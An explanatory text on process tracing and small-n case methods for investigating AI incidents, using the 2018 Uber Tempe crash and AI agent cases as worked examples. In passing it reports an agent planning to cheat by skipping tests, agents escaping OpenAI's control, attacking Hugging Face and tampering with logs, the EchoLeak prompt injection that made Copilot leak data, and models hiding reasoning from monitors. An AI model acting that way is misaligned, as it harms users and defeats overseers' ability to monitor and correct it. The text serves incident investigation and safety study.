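# Process tracing and small-n case methods for drawing causal lessons from AI incidents

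## What it means to find the cause of one AI failure

Process tracing and small-n comparison are methods for working out why something happened when there are too few comparable events for statistics. Process tracing tests explanations of an outcome in a single case against evidence about the steps that led to it. Small-n comparison draws causal conclusions from a few cases, usually between two and about a dozen (n is the number of cases). Political scientists did much to develop both methods, because wars and revolutions are rare and no two are alike. Serious failures of AI systems pose a similar problem. The company whose system failed wants to know what went wrong, while regulators and other companies want to know whether the same thing could happen elsewhere. A careful study of one failure can often tell the company what went wrong, but whether it can also tell the others what they want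 to know depends partly on what they mean by a cause.

### Incidents and near misses

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm. A near miss is an event that could plausibly have led to such harm but did not. Suppose a company uses a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software commands by itself) to maintain its website, and the agent deletes the live customer database. Customers lose their records, so this is an incident. If the deletion fails because the agent's password has expired, it is a near miss. The agent may have behaved identically in both cases. The incident leaves more to explain, because we need to know why nothing stopped the command as well as why the agent issued it.

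The first definition follows the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, which counts as harm any injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Its closest term to "near miss" is "AI hazard", which is broader because it covers circumstances as well as events. An unguarded database could be a hazard before any agent accessed it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI Incident Database, a public collection, counts "near harm" events as incidents while the OECD does not, and that legal definitions differ from both.

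### Singular and general claims

Philosophers call a causal claim singular if it is about one particular case and general if it is about cases of that kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives "The drought caused the famine" as an example of a singular claim and "Drowsy driving causes crashes" as an example of a general one. For the deleted database, a singular claim would be "The agent's access to the live database caused the loss of the records that night," and its general counterpart would be "Giving coding agents access to live databases causes data loss."

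An investigator can find good evidence for what caused a single failure. The command log records what the agent ran and when, and the permission settings show which account it used. An engineer can try the same command on a copy of the system without that account's access and see whether the command fails. Other causes, such as a faulty disk or an employee's mistyped script, would have left different traces.

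These findings give little support to the general claim. To support it, the investigator would also need to know about agents that had such access and deleted nothing, and about companies that kept agents out and lost data anyway. A single case covers neither. The data loss may also have depended on other conditions, such as a vague instruction and a missing backup. Strictly, the investigator has learned that access to a live database *can* lead to data loss in circumstances like these. That is still useful, and the philosopher Crasnow argues that case studies are valuable because they provide information on where a causal generalisation applies.

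Even a claim about what caused a single event can be vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Susan, who steals a bicycle from a shop where any theft leads to arrest. Her stealing caused the arrest, but her choice of the bicycle over the canoe did not. Similarly, whether a new model version caused the deletion depends on the comparison. The answer may be no compared with the previous version, which would have done the same, but yes compared with a human engineer. An investigator who names a cause should therefore also name the alternative it is being compared with.

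A related difficulty is that investigators often attribute an incident to an absence, such as the lack of a confirmation step before deletion. Some philosophers deny that an absence can cause anything. Others accept negative facts as causes, or treat a statement about an omission as a way of describing what did happen by contrast with what didn't. Investigators can hardly avoid citing absences, but many safeguards are missing in any incident, so singling one out assumes a standard for what should have been in place. Investigators should state that standard so that others can dispute it.

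A causal mechanism is the linked steps by which a cause produces its outcome. Definitions vary, but Wang (2026), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*, finds they share the idea that a mechanism in a particular case includes a chain of singular causes, where A brings about B, B brings about C, and so on to the outcome. In the database case, the chain might be that the agent was asked to "remove the test accounts", misread the request, found an unrestricted password, and carried out the deletion.

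Records can readily show that each of these steps took place, but it is harder to show that each step caused the next. Wang gives the example of a study of the Second Chechen War. The study established that schools and training camps went up after foreign insurgents arrived and before the turn to suicide bombing. A critic objected that this did not show that the camps caused the change in tactics, because the study offered no evidence on what would have happened without them. Wang's partial remedy is to look closely at the outcome, since different causes of the same kind of event tend to produce outcomes with different features. If the agent really misread a request about test accounts, one would expect it to have deleted tables with "test" in their names first, though the inference is only as reliable as that expectation.

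### Why statistics gives little help

The obvious way to support a general claim is to gather data on more cases and run a regression, the standard technique for estimating how an outcome varies with several factors. According to *Toward a Pluralistic Vision of Methodology* (Brady, Collier and Seawright, 2006), such data work well when there are many observations of comparable units and when researchers understand the causal pathways or control them through randomised experiments. Rare AI failures seldom meet either condition.

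The most obvious obstacle is the small number of incidents. Suppose that agents delete five databases in a year, four under a new model version and one under the old, and that both versions did the same amount of work. If the two versions were equally dangerous, a split at least this uneven would still occur three times in eight, and all five deletions would fall under the same version one time in sixteen. These odds also assume that the five events are independent, which they are not if a single flaw in one model caused several of them.

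The example also assumed that both versions did the same amount of work, but investigators rarely know whether this is true. To calculate a failure rate, they need the number of occasions on which the failure could have happened. Four deletions would be a rate of one in 2,500 over 10,000 working sessions, but one in 2.5 million over 10 million sessions. Public incident collections draw on press reports and volunteers' submissions, so they record failures but not uneventful sessions. The number of failures is also uncertain. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. They also list as an open problem whether a failure that recurs across many deployments of one model counts as one incident or many.

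AI systems also change quickly. Developers replace the model, the instructions around it and the tools it can use, often within months, so two failures a year apart may come from systems that share little beyond a brand name. Sidhu and colleagues note that a classification by technology drawn up before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". This is an extreme form of an old problem. King, Keohane and Verba (1994) warn in *Designing Social Inquiry* that when a question is urgent, the best data may be obsolete before anyone can accumulate them.

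Waiting for more cases does not always help, either. Brady and colleagues observe that there have been only about a dozen social revolutions, and that broadening the category would bring in events of a different kind. A more serious limitation, in their view, is that extra cases do not help when the study departs from a true experiment in ways that nobody can correct for, though they do help when the effect is faint and the sample small. For example, companies that give agents broad access may also be the ones that neglect backups, and studying a thousand more such companies would not separate the effects of the two.

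Some AI failures, such as wrong answers from a chatbot, are common enough to study well with ordinary statistics. A developer who can run the same system repeatedly can also produce observations at will, which researchers who study revolutions cannot do.

### Do case studies follow the logic of regression?

Political scientists have argued for decades over whether the study of one event can be rigorous. King and colleagues hold that quantitative and qualitative research differ only in style, and that both rest on a single logic of inference, which statistical models express most clearly. They think even unique events can be studied scientifically. Their example is the extinction of the dinosaurs 65 million years ago, which nobody can compare with a large class of similar events. The hypothesis that a meteorite struck the earth still has observable implications. Sediment of the right age should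 contain iridium, an element common in meteorites and rare on earth, and there should be a crater somewhere. The researcher should check as many such implications as possible, use methods that others can inspect, and report how uncertain the conclusion is. Checking the iridium alone would not be enough, because volcanic eruptions, the main rival explanation, would also account for it, as a footnote in the book explains.

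Brady and colleagues object to treating the statistician's table as the model for all evidence. They call a full row of such a table, which holds all the scores for one case, a "data-set observation". A "causal-process observation" is a piece of information about context, process or mechanism that helps to assess an explanation but isn't part of any table. For example, a table of AI failures might have columns for the model version, the agent's permissions and whether a backup existed. A log entry showing that the agent searched old files for a password shortly before the deletion would fit none of these columns, and other cases may have no similar entry, but investigators could still use it to decide between two accounts of what happened.

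An exploding star could have deposited the iridium found in rock from the time the dinosaurs died out, but it would also have left plutonium-244, and researchers found none. Such evidence also overturned a regression. The economist John Lott had concluded from a large statistical study that the media's early call of Florida in the 2000 presidential election cost George W. Bush many votes in the state's panhandle. Brady worked out the sequence of events that would have had to occur for the call to cost that many votes, and showed that they had not occurred.

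Beck (2010), in *Causal Process “Observation”*, objects that the advice amounts to good research design of a kind that quantitative researchers already regard as central. Beck had argued earlier that causal process observations may help explain a single event but contribute nothing to general causal claims. That objection, which Brady and colleagues report and try to answer, bears more directly on AI incidents.

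Their answer relies on cases from the history of science, and childbed fever is perhaps the most telling. Vienna's General Hospital had two maternity clinics, the first for training doctors and the second for training midwives. Between 1839 and 1847, the death rate in the first was more than two and a half times that in the second. Ignaz Semmelweis, who worked in the first clinic, could not explain the difference until a student's knife pricked a colleague's finger during an autopsy and the colleague died of the same disease as the mothers. Medical students attended autopsies and midwives did not, so Semmelweis inferred that the students were carrying infectious matter from the corpses. He ordered them to disinfect their hands, and deaths in the first clinic fell to the level of the second.

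One death led to a general claim here, but the fall in the death rate confirmed it, and seeing that fall requires comparing rows in a table. The story shows that the two kinds of evidence work well together, which is Brady and colleagues' main point. Much of Beck's objection still stands, though, because the single case suggested the general cause but did not prove it.

An AI incident investigator can learn from both camps. King and colleagues are right that an explanation must imply something that could turn out false, and that its author must tell readers the method and the degree of doubt. Their critics are right that adding observations does not by itself strengthen the evidence. A hundred log entries that fit both of two rival explanations don't help an investigator choose between them, while one entry that fits only one explanation may settle the question. Brady and colleagues accept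 that such evidence still requires strong assumptions, and that a narrative may be of little use without an argument for why a given fact is diagnostic. They also discuss a warning from Shively, a fellow political scientist, that cases with extreme outcomes often have unusual causes, so an explanation can be correct for such a case and hold nowhere else. The warning is especially relevant to AI incidents because investigators usually pick them for their extreme outcomes.

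### The methods and the order of work

The methods differ mainly in where their evidence comes from. Within-case evidence, such as logs, permission settings, messages between staff, and interviews, comes from the event itself, while cross-case evidence comes from comparing the event with others.

Process tracing relies on the first kind. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines it as the "systematic examination of diagnostic evidence" in light of the investigator's questions and hypotheses. The investigator works out what evidence each rival explanation would have left if it were true, looks for that evidence, and uses four standard tests to judge how much each piece should count.

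Counterfactual analysis means asking what would have happened had some condition been different. A historian has to imagine the answer, using knowledge of how people and institutions usually behave. An investigator of an AI failure can sometimes test part of the answer by experiment, restoring a recorded state of the system, changing one thing and running it again.

A most-similar comparison takes cases that are alike in most respects but differ in outcome, and looks for the difference that explains the outcomes. For example, it might compare two companies that gave the same agent the same task when only one lost its data. A most-different comparison takes cases with little in common except the failure and looks for what else they share. Both use cross-case evidence, and both are weak alone because any two companies differ in more ways than one. Collier thinks such designs have great value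 but urgently need within-case analysis to supplement them.

An investigator usually starts by defining the exact outcome to explain and saving the records before routine deletion removes them. The next step is to establish the sequence of events. Collier puts description before explanation, advising "good snapshots at a series of specific moments" before any account of change. The investigator then lists the rival explanations, tests them against evidence from inside the case, and weighs the results together. After that, the investigator asks the counterfactual question, compares the case with similar ones, and finally draws a lesson and states its scope conditions, which are the systems and circumstances it applies to. In practice the steps overlap. King and colleagues remark that the best research design often falls apart when the first observations come in, and an investigator who finds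 an unexpected command in the log may have to redefine the outcome.

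## Defining the outcome and reconstructing the sequence of events

Mistakes in defining the outcome or establishing the sequence of events carry through to the rest of an investigation. A fatal car crash from 2018 is a good practice case because it left unusually full records, which a public agency analysed in detail.

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo test SUV struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the SUV with experimental driving software. The software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning blame, took 20 months to finish its inquiry. The facts below come mainly from the NTSB's *Collision Between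 Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### Stating the outcome as a contrast

The investigator should write the outcome in the form "this happened rather than that", because an outcome, like a cause, needs a named alternative. For example, "Why did the car hit her?" and "Why did the car not brake?" have different answers.

Suppose the outcome is that the software did not brake hard after recognising the danger, and the alternative is that it braked as hard as it could. The explanation then lies in a few design rules. The software recognised an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g), or for a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second so that it could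 check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber said it had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake at its permitted maximum only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, even if braking hard would have reduced the force of the impact.

Now suppose the outcome is that the software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact rather than 5.6 seconds before, when its radar first detected the woman. The software's failure to classify her as a pedestrian at any point now matters instead of the braking rules. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and at each switch it discarded her earlier positions when predicting where she would go. It therefore repeatedly treated her as a new object that was standing still, or as traffic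 moving along the next lane. Correct classification might not have been enough, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing a road away from a crosswalk. At best, it could have inferred such a path by tracking her steadily as a pedestrian.

The operator's conduct matters for explaining a third contrast, why she took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact rather than stopping the car in time. She had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond.

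The broadest contrast, between the car hitting the woman and missing her, makes all these facts relevant again and adds others. The woman had crossed in front of an approaching car, and the NTSB considered the level of methamphetamine in her blood strongly indicative of impairment. The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies regarded the two systems as incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its emergency braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

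The right contrast depends on the purpose of the investigation. An engineer repairing the software needs the second, while a regulator deciding whether to allow such tests may need the broadest. It is a mistake to treat the answer to one question as the answer to another. The NTSB identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. This explains why she did not intervene, but not why she needed to. The agency listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's crossing, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing as contributing factors.

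The alternative in a contrast should also be something that could have happened. Asking why the operator did not react 5.6 seconds before impact would be unfair, because the car was still coming out of a curve and even an attentive driver might not have been looking that way. The NTSB therefore also counted from 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car reached the straight. The description of the outcome should not contain a cause. An investigator who writes "a distracted operator failed to stop the car" has already assumed part of what the investigation is meant to find out.

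### Building the sequence

The next task is to compile a dated list of events, with a source and a confidence grade for each. The NTSB's second-by-second table gives times, speeds, classifications and actions, but has no confidence column. A simple three-level scale would be enough. An entry is graded "high" if an instrument recorded the event directly, "medium" if it rests on one party's account or an inference from records, and "low" if the evidence leaves open whether the event happened. The graded sequence for the Tempe crash follows. It refers to lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

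| Time | Event | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2017 | Uber reduces the crew of each test vehicle from two operators to one | Uber's account | Medium |
| 9:16 p.m. | A television show starts streaming on the operator's account | Streaming provider's records | High |
| 6 seconds before impact | The operator looks down towards the centre console | Inward-facing camera | High |
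| Same moment | She is watching the show | Inference from the camera and streaming records | Medium |
| 5.6 seconds | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Software data | High |
| 5.2 to 2.5 seconds | The lidar classification switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" | Software data | High |
| 1.5 seconds | The software classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Software data | High |
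| 1.2 seconds | The software classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, and the one-second hold on braking begins | Software data | High |
| About 1 second | The operator looks up | Inward-facing camera | High |
| 0.2 seconds | The alert sounds | Software data | High |
| 0.2 to 0.02 seconds | The gradual slowdown takes effect | Software data, unclear because of a communication delay | Low |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator takes the wheel at 39 mph | Software data | High |
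| 0.7 seconds after impact | The operator brakes | Software data | High |

Most of the high grades depend on data that Uber supplied about its own product, which would normally be a reason for caution. The NTSB could check some of the data on the car's movement against Volvo's built-in recorders, which had stored much of the same information, and the two sets agreed. Nothing outside Uber's system could confirm the classifications in the same way.

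The car slowed from almost 45 mph to 39 mph in the last few seconds because the software was preparing for a right turn at the next junction, which it had planned 3.6 seconds before impact. Anyone who saw only the speeds, and not the full sequence, might wrongly conclude that the software was reacting to the woman.

The sequence should also include people's accounts, each attributed to its source. An early NTSB report included the operator's statement that she had been monitoring the driving system's interface and that neither of her phones was in use until she called for help. The interface was a tablet on the dashboard, and its data showed that she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes of the trip. Video showed her placing a phone at the bottom of the console before she set off, and according to a streaming provider's records, a show was playing throughout the trip. Together, these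 records make her account very hard to believe. But the streaming records alone do not prove that she was watching, and the phone was out of the camera's view, so "she was watching the show" remains an inference and is graded as one in the table.

Video can also misrepresent what a driver could have seen. In the recordings from the forward-facing cameras, the woman emerges from the dark only about two seconds before impact, which suggests that nobody could have seen her in time. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that visibility was much better than in the video. A police officer driving towards a stand-in with a bicycle could see the person from 637 feet away. The test was imperfect, since the car was moving at 5 mph and the officer presumably knew what to look for. Still, it showed that the poor visibility in the video came from the camera.

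Early figures also change. KQED's *Safety Agency*, a news story on the NTSB's first findings, reported that the software identified the need for emergency braking about 1.3 seconds before impact, while the final report gave 1.2 seconds. The difference is trivial here, but investigators should keep dated versions of the sequence so that readers can see what changed and why.

### How far back to go

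The chosen contrast also determines where the sequence should start. An investigator needs only six seconds of events to explain the software's behaviour, but has to go back months to explain why a lone operator could watch television at work.

Uber's testing group had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and the remaining operator had to note unusual events as well as watch the road. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that, before the crash, anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator involved. The company also had reason to expect pedestrians to cross away from crosswalks,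 because its training course included them and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

These earlier entries are harder to grade than the final seconds. Uber kept records of its video checks only when it found an infraction, so it could not document how often it had checked. Eighteen violations might mean that phone use was rare or that Uber rarely checked. The entries are also harder to connect to the outcome. The dates show that the second operator was gone before the crash, but not that a second operator would have kept the first one watching the road. Choosing between rival explanations of the crash requires tests beyond the chronology.

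### What AI agents leave behind

An AI agent that reads email or writes code has no radar or dashboard camera, so its traces are of a different kind. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out which records an investigator needs and which causes each can reveal. They sort causes into three groups:

- *System factors* are design and development choices that stay the same from one use to the next. Examples are the training data, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its users and tools.
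- *Contextual factors* belong to the particular use, such as an ambiguous request, a tool with more permissions than the task needs, or a web page containing hostile instructions.
- *Cognitive errors* are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term describes faults in the agent's visible behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind.

They then match these causes to three categories of record.

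| Category | Records | Causes they can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | System prompts and scaffolding logs | System |
| Activity logs | Users' requests and outside information, such as web pages | Contextual |
| Activity logs | The model's written reasoning, responses and actions, with timestamps | All three |
| System documentation and access | Design documents, change logs and the code itself | System |
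| System documentation and access | Exact version and settings, and access to the model | All three, mainly by reconstructing the incident |
| Tool information | Permissions, versions, errors, and the tool's state before and after | Contextual |

The Tempe crash shows why investigators need design documentation as well as logs. The software's data showed that the predicted path kept returning to "static", but to explain this, investigators had to know that the software was designed to drop an object's history whenever its classification changed. Similarly, an AI agent's log might show that it ignored an instruction, but investigators would need the change log to learn that the developer had rewritten the system prompt the day before.

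Documentation does not always show what caused an incident. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which then became excessively flattering. The company knew what it had changed, but as Ezell and colleagues recount, it could say only that several changes that had looked beneficial separately "may have played a part" in combination. A language model's behaviour comes from training, and a record of that training does not explain the behaviour in the way that rules engineers wrote and can read explain a chain of events in a car's software.

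Investigators can easily overlook tool information because much of it lies outside the agent's logs. For example, an agent's browser snapshots may not show that the user accepted a data-sharing policy in an earlier session. For the deleted customer database, the log would contain the command, but the investigator would also need to know the account's permissions and the state of the backups at the time.

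### EchoLeak and the limits of a public record

Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant with access to a user's email and documents. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that would make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user clicking anything. Researchers demonstrated the flaw and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it, so it was closer to a near miss than an incident.

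The public advisories give enough detail to outline what happened. A hostile email reached an inbox that Copilot could read, the scaffolding failed to filter it, the model followed the instructions, and the scaffolding failed to stop the confidential data from leaving. Outsiders do not know how Microsoft had designed the filters, so they cannot tell whether the filters had a fault or had never covered this kind of attack. They also know little about which wordings of the email would have worked, and they cannot tell whether the model misclassified the hidden text as a request from its user or classified it as hostile and followed it anyway.

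Marking outside text more clearly might help if the model confused the two sources, but would probably achieve little if it recognised the attack and obeyed anyway. To determine which happened, Ezell and colleagues would want the full activity logs, the model's written reasoning, and the documentation of Microsoft's defences before and after the fix. That documentation would also let investigators judge whether the fix dealt with the cause or only blocked the one attack the researchers had shown.

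An investigator limited to public sources can often establish the broad sequence of events, such as an email coming in and data going out, but not the mechanism in between. They can still answer contrastive questions at that level of detail. For example, they can explain why Copilot was exposed to a stranger's text rather than isolated from it, because its access to the inbox is public knowledge.

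### Keeping the evidence

Some evidence disappears within hours. Nobody tested the Tempe operator's blood for drugs or alcohol. The police expert who examined her at the scene saw no grounds for a test. Uber's policy required one after a crash, but her supervisor, who was also at the scene, did not ask for it. The NTSB relied on the expert's examination to rule out impairment, a conclusion that may well be right but that no one can now check.

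Logs of AI agents usually last longer, though not indefinitely. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. Such limits protect privacy, but if harm comes to light after six weeks, there may be no logs left. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default retention period that developers can extend when an incident needs investigating, and longer periods from the start for risky uses, such as agents that handle money. Before any analysis, the investigator should ask everyone involved to suspend routine deletion and preserve the logs, along with the exact model version and settings needed for a later re-run.

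Agents may also interfere with the record. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents had tried to tamper with logs while cheating on their test. A log that the agent can write to should get a lower grade than one stored out of its reach.

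The same incident shows how much a reconstruction depends on the company that holds the records. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI gave it and METR, another outside research group, unusually good access, including more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But OpenAI defined the incident period, 7 to 13 July. The investigators first planned two days on OpenAI's premises and returned twice, the second time because they had noted that the transcripts were incomplete and OpenAI had offered a fuller set (METR, 2026). An incident report should state who chose the time window and the sample, because an event missing from the sequence may have happened but been left out of the sample.

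### Written reasoning as testimony

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they act. This text can seem to show directly what caused the model's actions. Ezell and colleagues mention an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought contained a plan to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. No other record would have shown the plan as clearly.

It is safer to treat a model's written reasoning as testimony. Other records contradicted the Tempe operator's account of her own conduct. A model's reasoning is also an account by the party under investigation, and it may not reflect what drove the behaviour, even if nothing like lying is involved. Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer, and a finding that penalising models for reasoning about cheating can teach them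 to hide it.

Testimony is still evidence. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, found that a second AI model judged an agent's conduct better when it could read the agent's reasoning, and that follow-up questions helped further. But this evidence is getting weaker. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are declining. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are declining faster than AISI had anticipated.

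*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Previously tested models could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

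OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the same two abilities, reasoning without writing it down and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Models that predicted text better were also better at unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning or training on text produced by other models could increase control over written reasoning. OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become more capable.

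These studies measure what models can do, mostly when instructed to. AISI has no figures on how often models leave things out of their written reasoning in ordinary use, so its results do not show that the reasoning in any given incident is false. They do weaken the common inference that a model had no harmful plan because none appears in its written reasoning. That inference is fair if the model can do little without writing it down, but much less safe if the model can do, without writing anything down, work that would take a student 40 minutes.

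Outside investigators may not see the original reasoning text. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of what AI companies let others observe, found in May 2026 that OpenAI gave its customers summaries of the reasoning, and that some Anthropic models left it out by default. A summary is more like secondhand evidence, and it may omit details that matter to the investigator. There may also be less written reasoning to examine. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, reported that OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, though not by design.

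An entry in the sequence of events such as "the agent decided to look for a password" should get no more than a medium grade if only the agent's written reasoning supports it. If the action log shows that the agent then opened the files it had named, the investigator can be confident that it carried out the search it described, but its written reasoning would still be the only evidence of why it wanted the password.

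## Testing rival explanations with evidence from inside the case

Knowing the sequence of events rules out some explanations, but several usually remain. The investigators in Tempe knew to a tenth of a second what the software was doing, but they still had to work out how much the software, the braking rules and the operator each contributed to the crash.

### The procedure

An investigator who uses process tracing goes through five steps:

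1. Write down at least two explanations, each specific enough to turn out wrong.
2. Spell out each one as a chain of steps, naming who or what did what, and in what order.
3. For each step, list the traces it should have left, and ask whether a rival explanation would have left the same ones.
4. Look for the traces, and record which are missing as well as which turn up.
5. Revise the confidence placed in each explanation, and return to the first step if none of them survives.

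The first step requires explanations that describe a mechanism and imply particular traces, as the three in the table do. "The software failed" is too vague, because almost any record of the crash would fit it.

| Explanation | Chain of steps | Traces it should have left |
|---|---|---|
| Perception software | The sensors detect the woman. The software keeps reclassifying her and discards her past positions. It foresees no collision until she is in the car's lane. | Early detection in the log; a new prediction that she is standing still after each change; no braking plan for her until the end |
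| Suppressed braking | The software recognises the emergency while braking could still save her. The one-second hold blocks the brakes. The car hits her. | A recognised emergency; one second without emergency braking; signs that the braking Uber allowed could have avoided her |
| Inattention under weak supervision | Uber seldom checks its operators. The operator gets used to looking at her phone. She looks down while the woman crosses and sees her too late. | Few video reviews; long downward looks throughout the trip; a clear view of the road; enough time for an attentive driver to stop |

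The list should also include mundane explanations, such as worn brakes, failed sensors or a tired operator, which are usually easy to check. If investigators leave out the true explanation, the best of the others will look stronger than it is. In Tempe, the NTSB inspected the brakes, lights and tyres and found no defects. It also used phone and work records to establish that the operator could have slept for seven hours the night before.

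Investigators should write down their predictions before they search the records, because people who already know what the records contain easily persuade themselves that their favourite explanation implied it. A dated list of predictions fixes in advance what would count as failure. Writing the list also helps investigators work out what to ask for, since they would request a tablet's touch log only after thinking that a tap would leave an entry. Crasnow argues in *Process Tracing and Narrative Science* that a trace becomes evidence only in relation to some hypothesis and to what the investigator already knows or assumes.

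The rule has exceptions. Crasnow compares the investigator to a detective, who moves back and forth between clues and suspects and reconsiders old clues when an alibi turns out to be a lie. *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* (Mahoney, 2012) points out that an investigator may also find a decisive clue that nobody predicted, and only then think of the explanation it supports. The investigator should then test that explanation against evidence that did not suggest it, which can come from the same case. For example, if an engineer guesses from two entries in the Tempe log that the software was discarding the woman's history, the remaining entries and the design documents could still show that the guess is wrong.

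Anyone who writes such predictions for the Tempe crash today already knows the answers, so the case can illustrate the procedure but cannot show that it would have found the right answer.

### The four tests

Some traces matter much more than others. In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four kinds of test, which Andrew Bennett later sorted by whether an explanation must pass the test to survive and whether passing is enough to establish it. The table follows Collier's version, which also gives the effect on rival explanations.

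| Test | Must it pass? | Is passing enough? | If the evidence turns up | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | No | No | The explanation gains some support; rivals weaken slightly | The explanation weakens slightly; rivals strengthen slightly |
| Hoop | Yes | No | The explanation stays in contention; rivals weaken somewhat | The explanation drops out; rivals strengthen somewhat |
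| Smoking gun | No | Yes | The explanation stands; rivals weaken substantially | The explanation weakens somewhat; rivals strengthen somewhat |
| Doubly decisive | Yes | Yes | The explanation stands; rivals drop out | The explanation drops out; rivals strengthen substantially |

A hoop test is named for the hoop an explanation must jump through to deserve further attention. A smoking gun in a suspect's hand is close to proof of guilt, but its absence proves little because most murderers aren't caught holding the weapon. Collier warns against applying the four categories rigidly, because which one fits depends partly on what the investigator already knows and on the exact wording of the explanation.

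The analysis of the Tempe case relied heavily on hoop tests. If the sensors had simply missed the woman, the log would contain no early detection. It shows one when she was about 350 feet away, which rules out that explanation.

The suppressed-braking explanation must pass a harder hoop test. The one-second hold could have turned a miss into a collision only if the braking that Uber allowed was still enough to avoid the woman when the hold began. But the hold began because avoiding her already required braking harder than 0.71 g, the most that Uber let the software use. The hold alone therefore does not explain why the car hit her, although it may help to explain why the car hit her at 39 mph rather than more slowly.

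The evidence does not rule out a slightly broader version of the explanation, that Uber's braking rules as a whole, including the 0.71 g limit, caused the collision. Police tests showed that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that stretch of road. In Volvo's simulation, the car began braking 1.4 seconds before impact and usually missed the woman because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. Uber's software recognised the emergency slightly later than that, so the simulation leaves the broader explanation possible but does not prove it. An investigator who had written only "suppressed braking" could have argued either that the explanation had failed or that it had survived.

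Inattention also has to pass a hoop test, since it cannot explain the crash if an attentive driver could not have prevented it either. The NTSB calculated that a driver could have stopped before reaching the woman by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of entering the straight. That estimate looks cautious, because the car was then about 243 feet away and would have needed only about 70 feet to stop from 44 mph at 0.92 g. The explanation passes the test, but this does not confirm it, because attentive drivers sometimes fail to react too.

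The best smoking gun is the software's record of its own predictions. The woman was walking across the road, but after nearly every change of classification the software predicted that she would stay where she was. This happened several times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact. The record is hard to explain unless the software was discarding the history of her movement, and the design documents show that it was built to do so. If the record had been lost, this explanation would have been weaker but still possible.

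The operator's employment record is a straw in the wind. Uber had never reprimanded her, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. This counts against the idea that she was habitually inattentive, but only slightly, because Uber gave the award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative, and rarely watched the videos that would have shown where she was looking.

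Nothing in the record is doubly decisive for the crash as a whole, meaning that it establishes one of the three explanations and eliminates the other two. Investigators can come close on narrower questions. The operator told the NTSB that she had been interacting with the tablet just before the crash. Tapping it should have left entries in the touch log, and little else would have. The log contains none for that period, so the claim fails. She could still have been reading the tablet without touching it, but the camera shows her looking lower, towards where she had put her phone.

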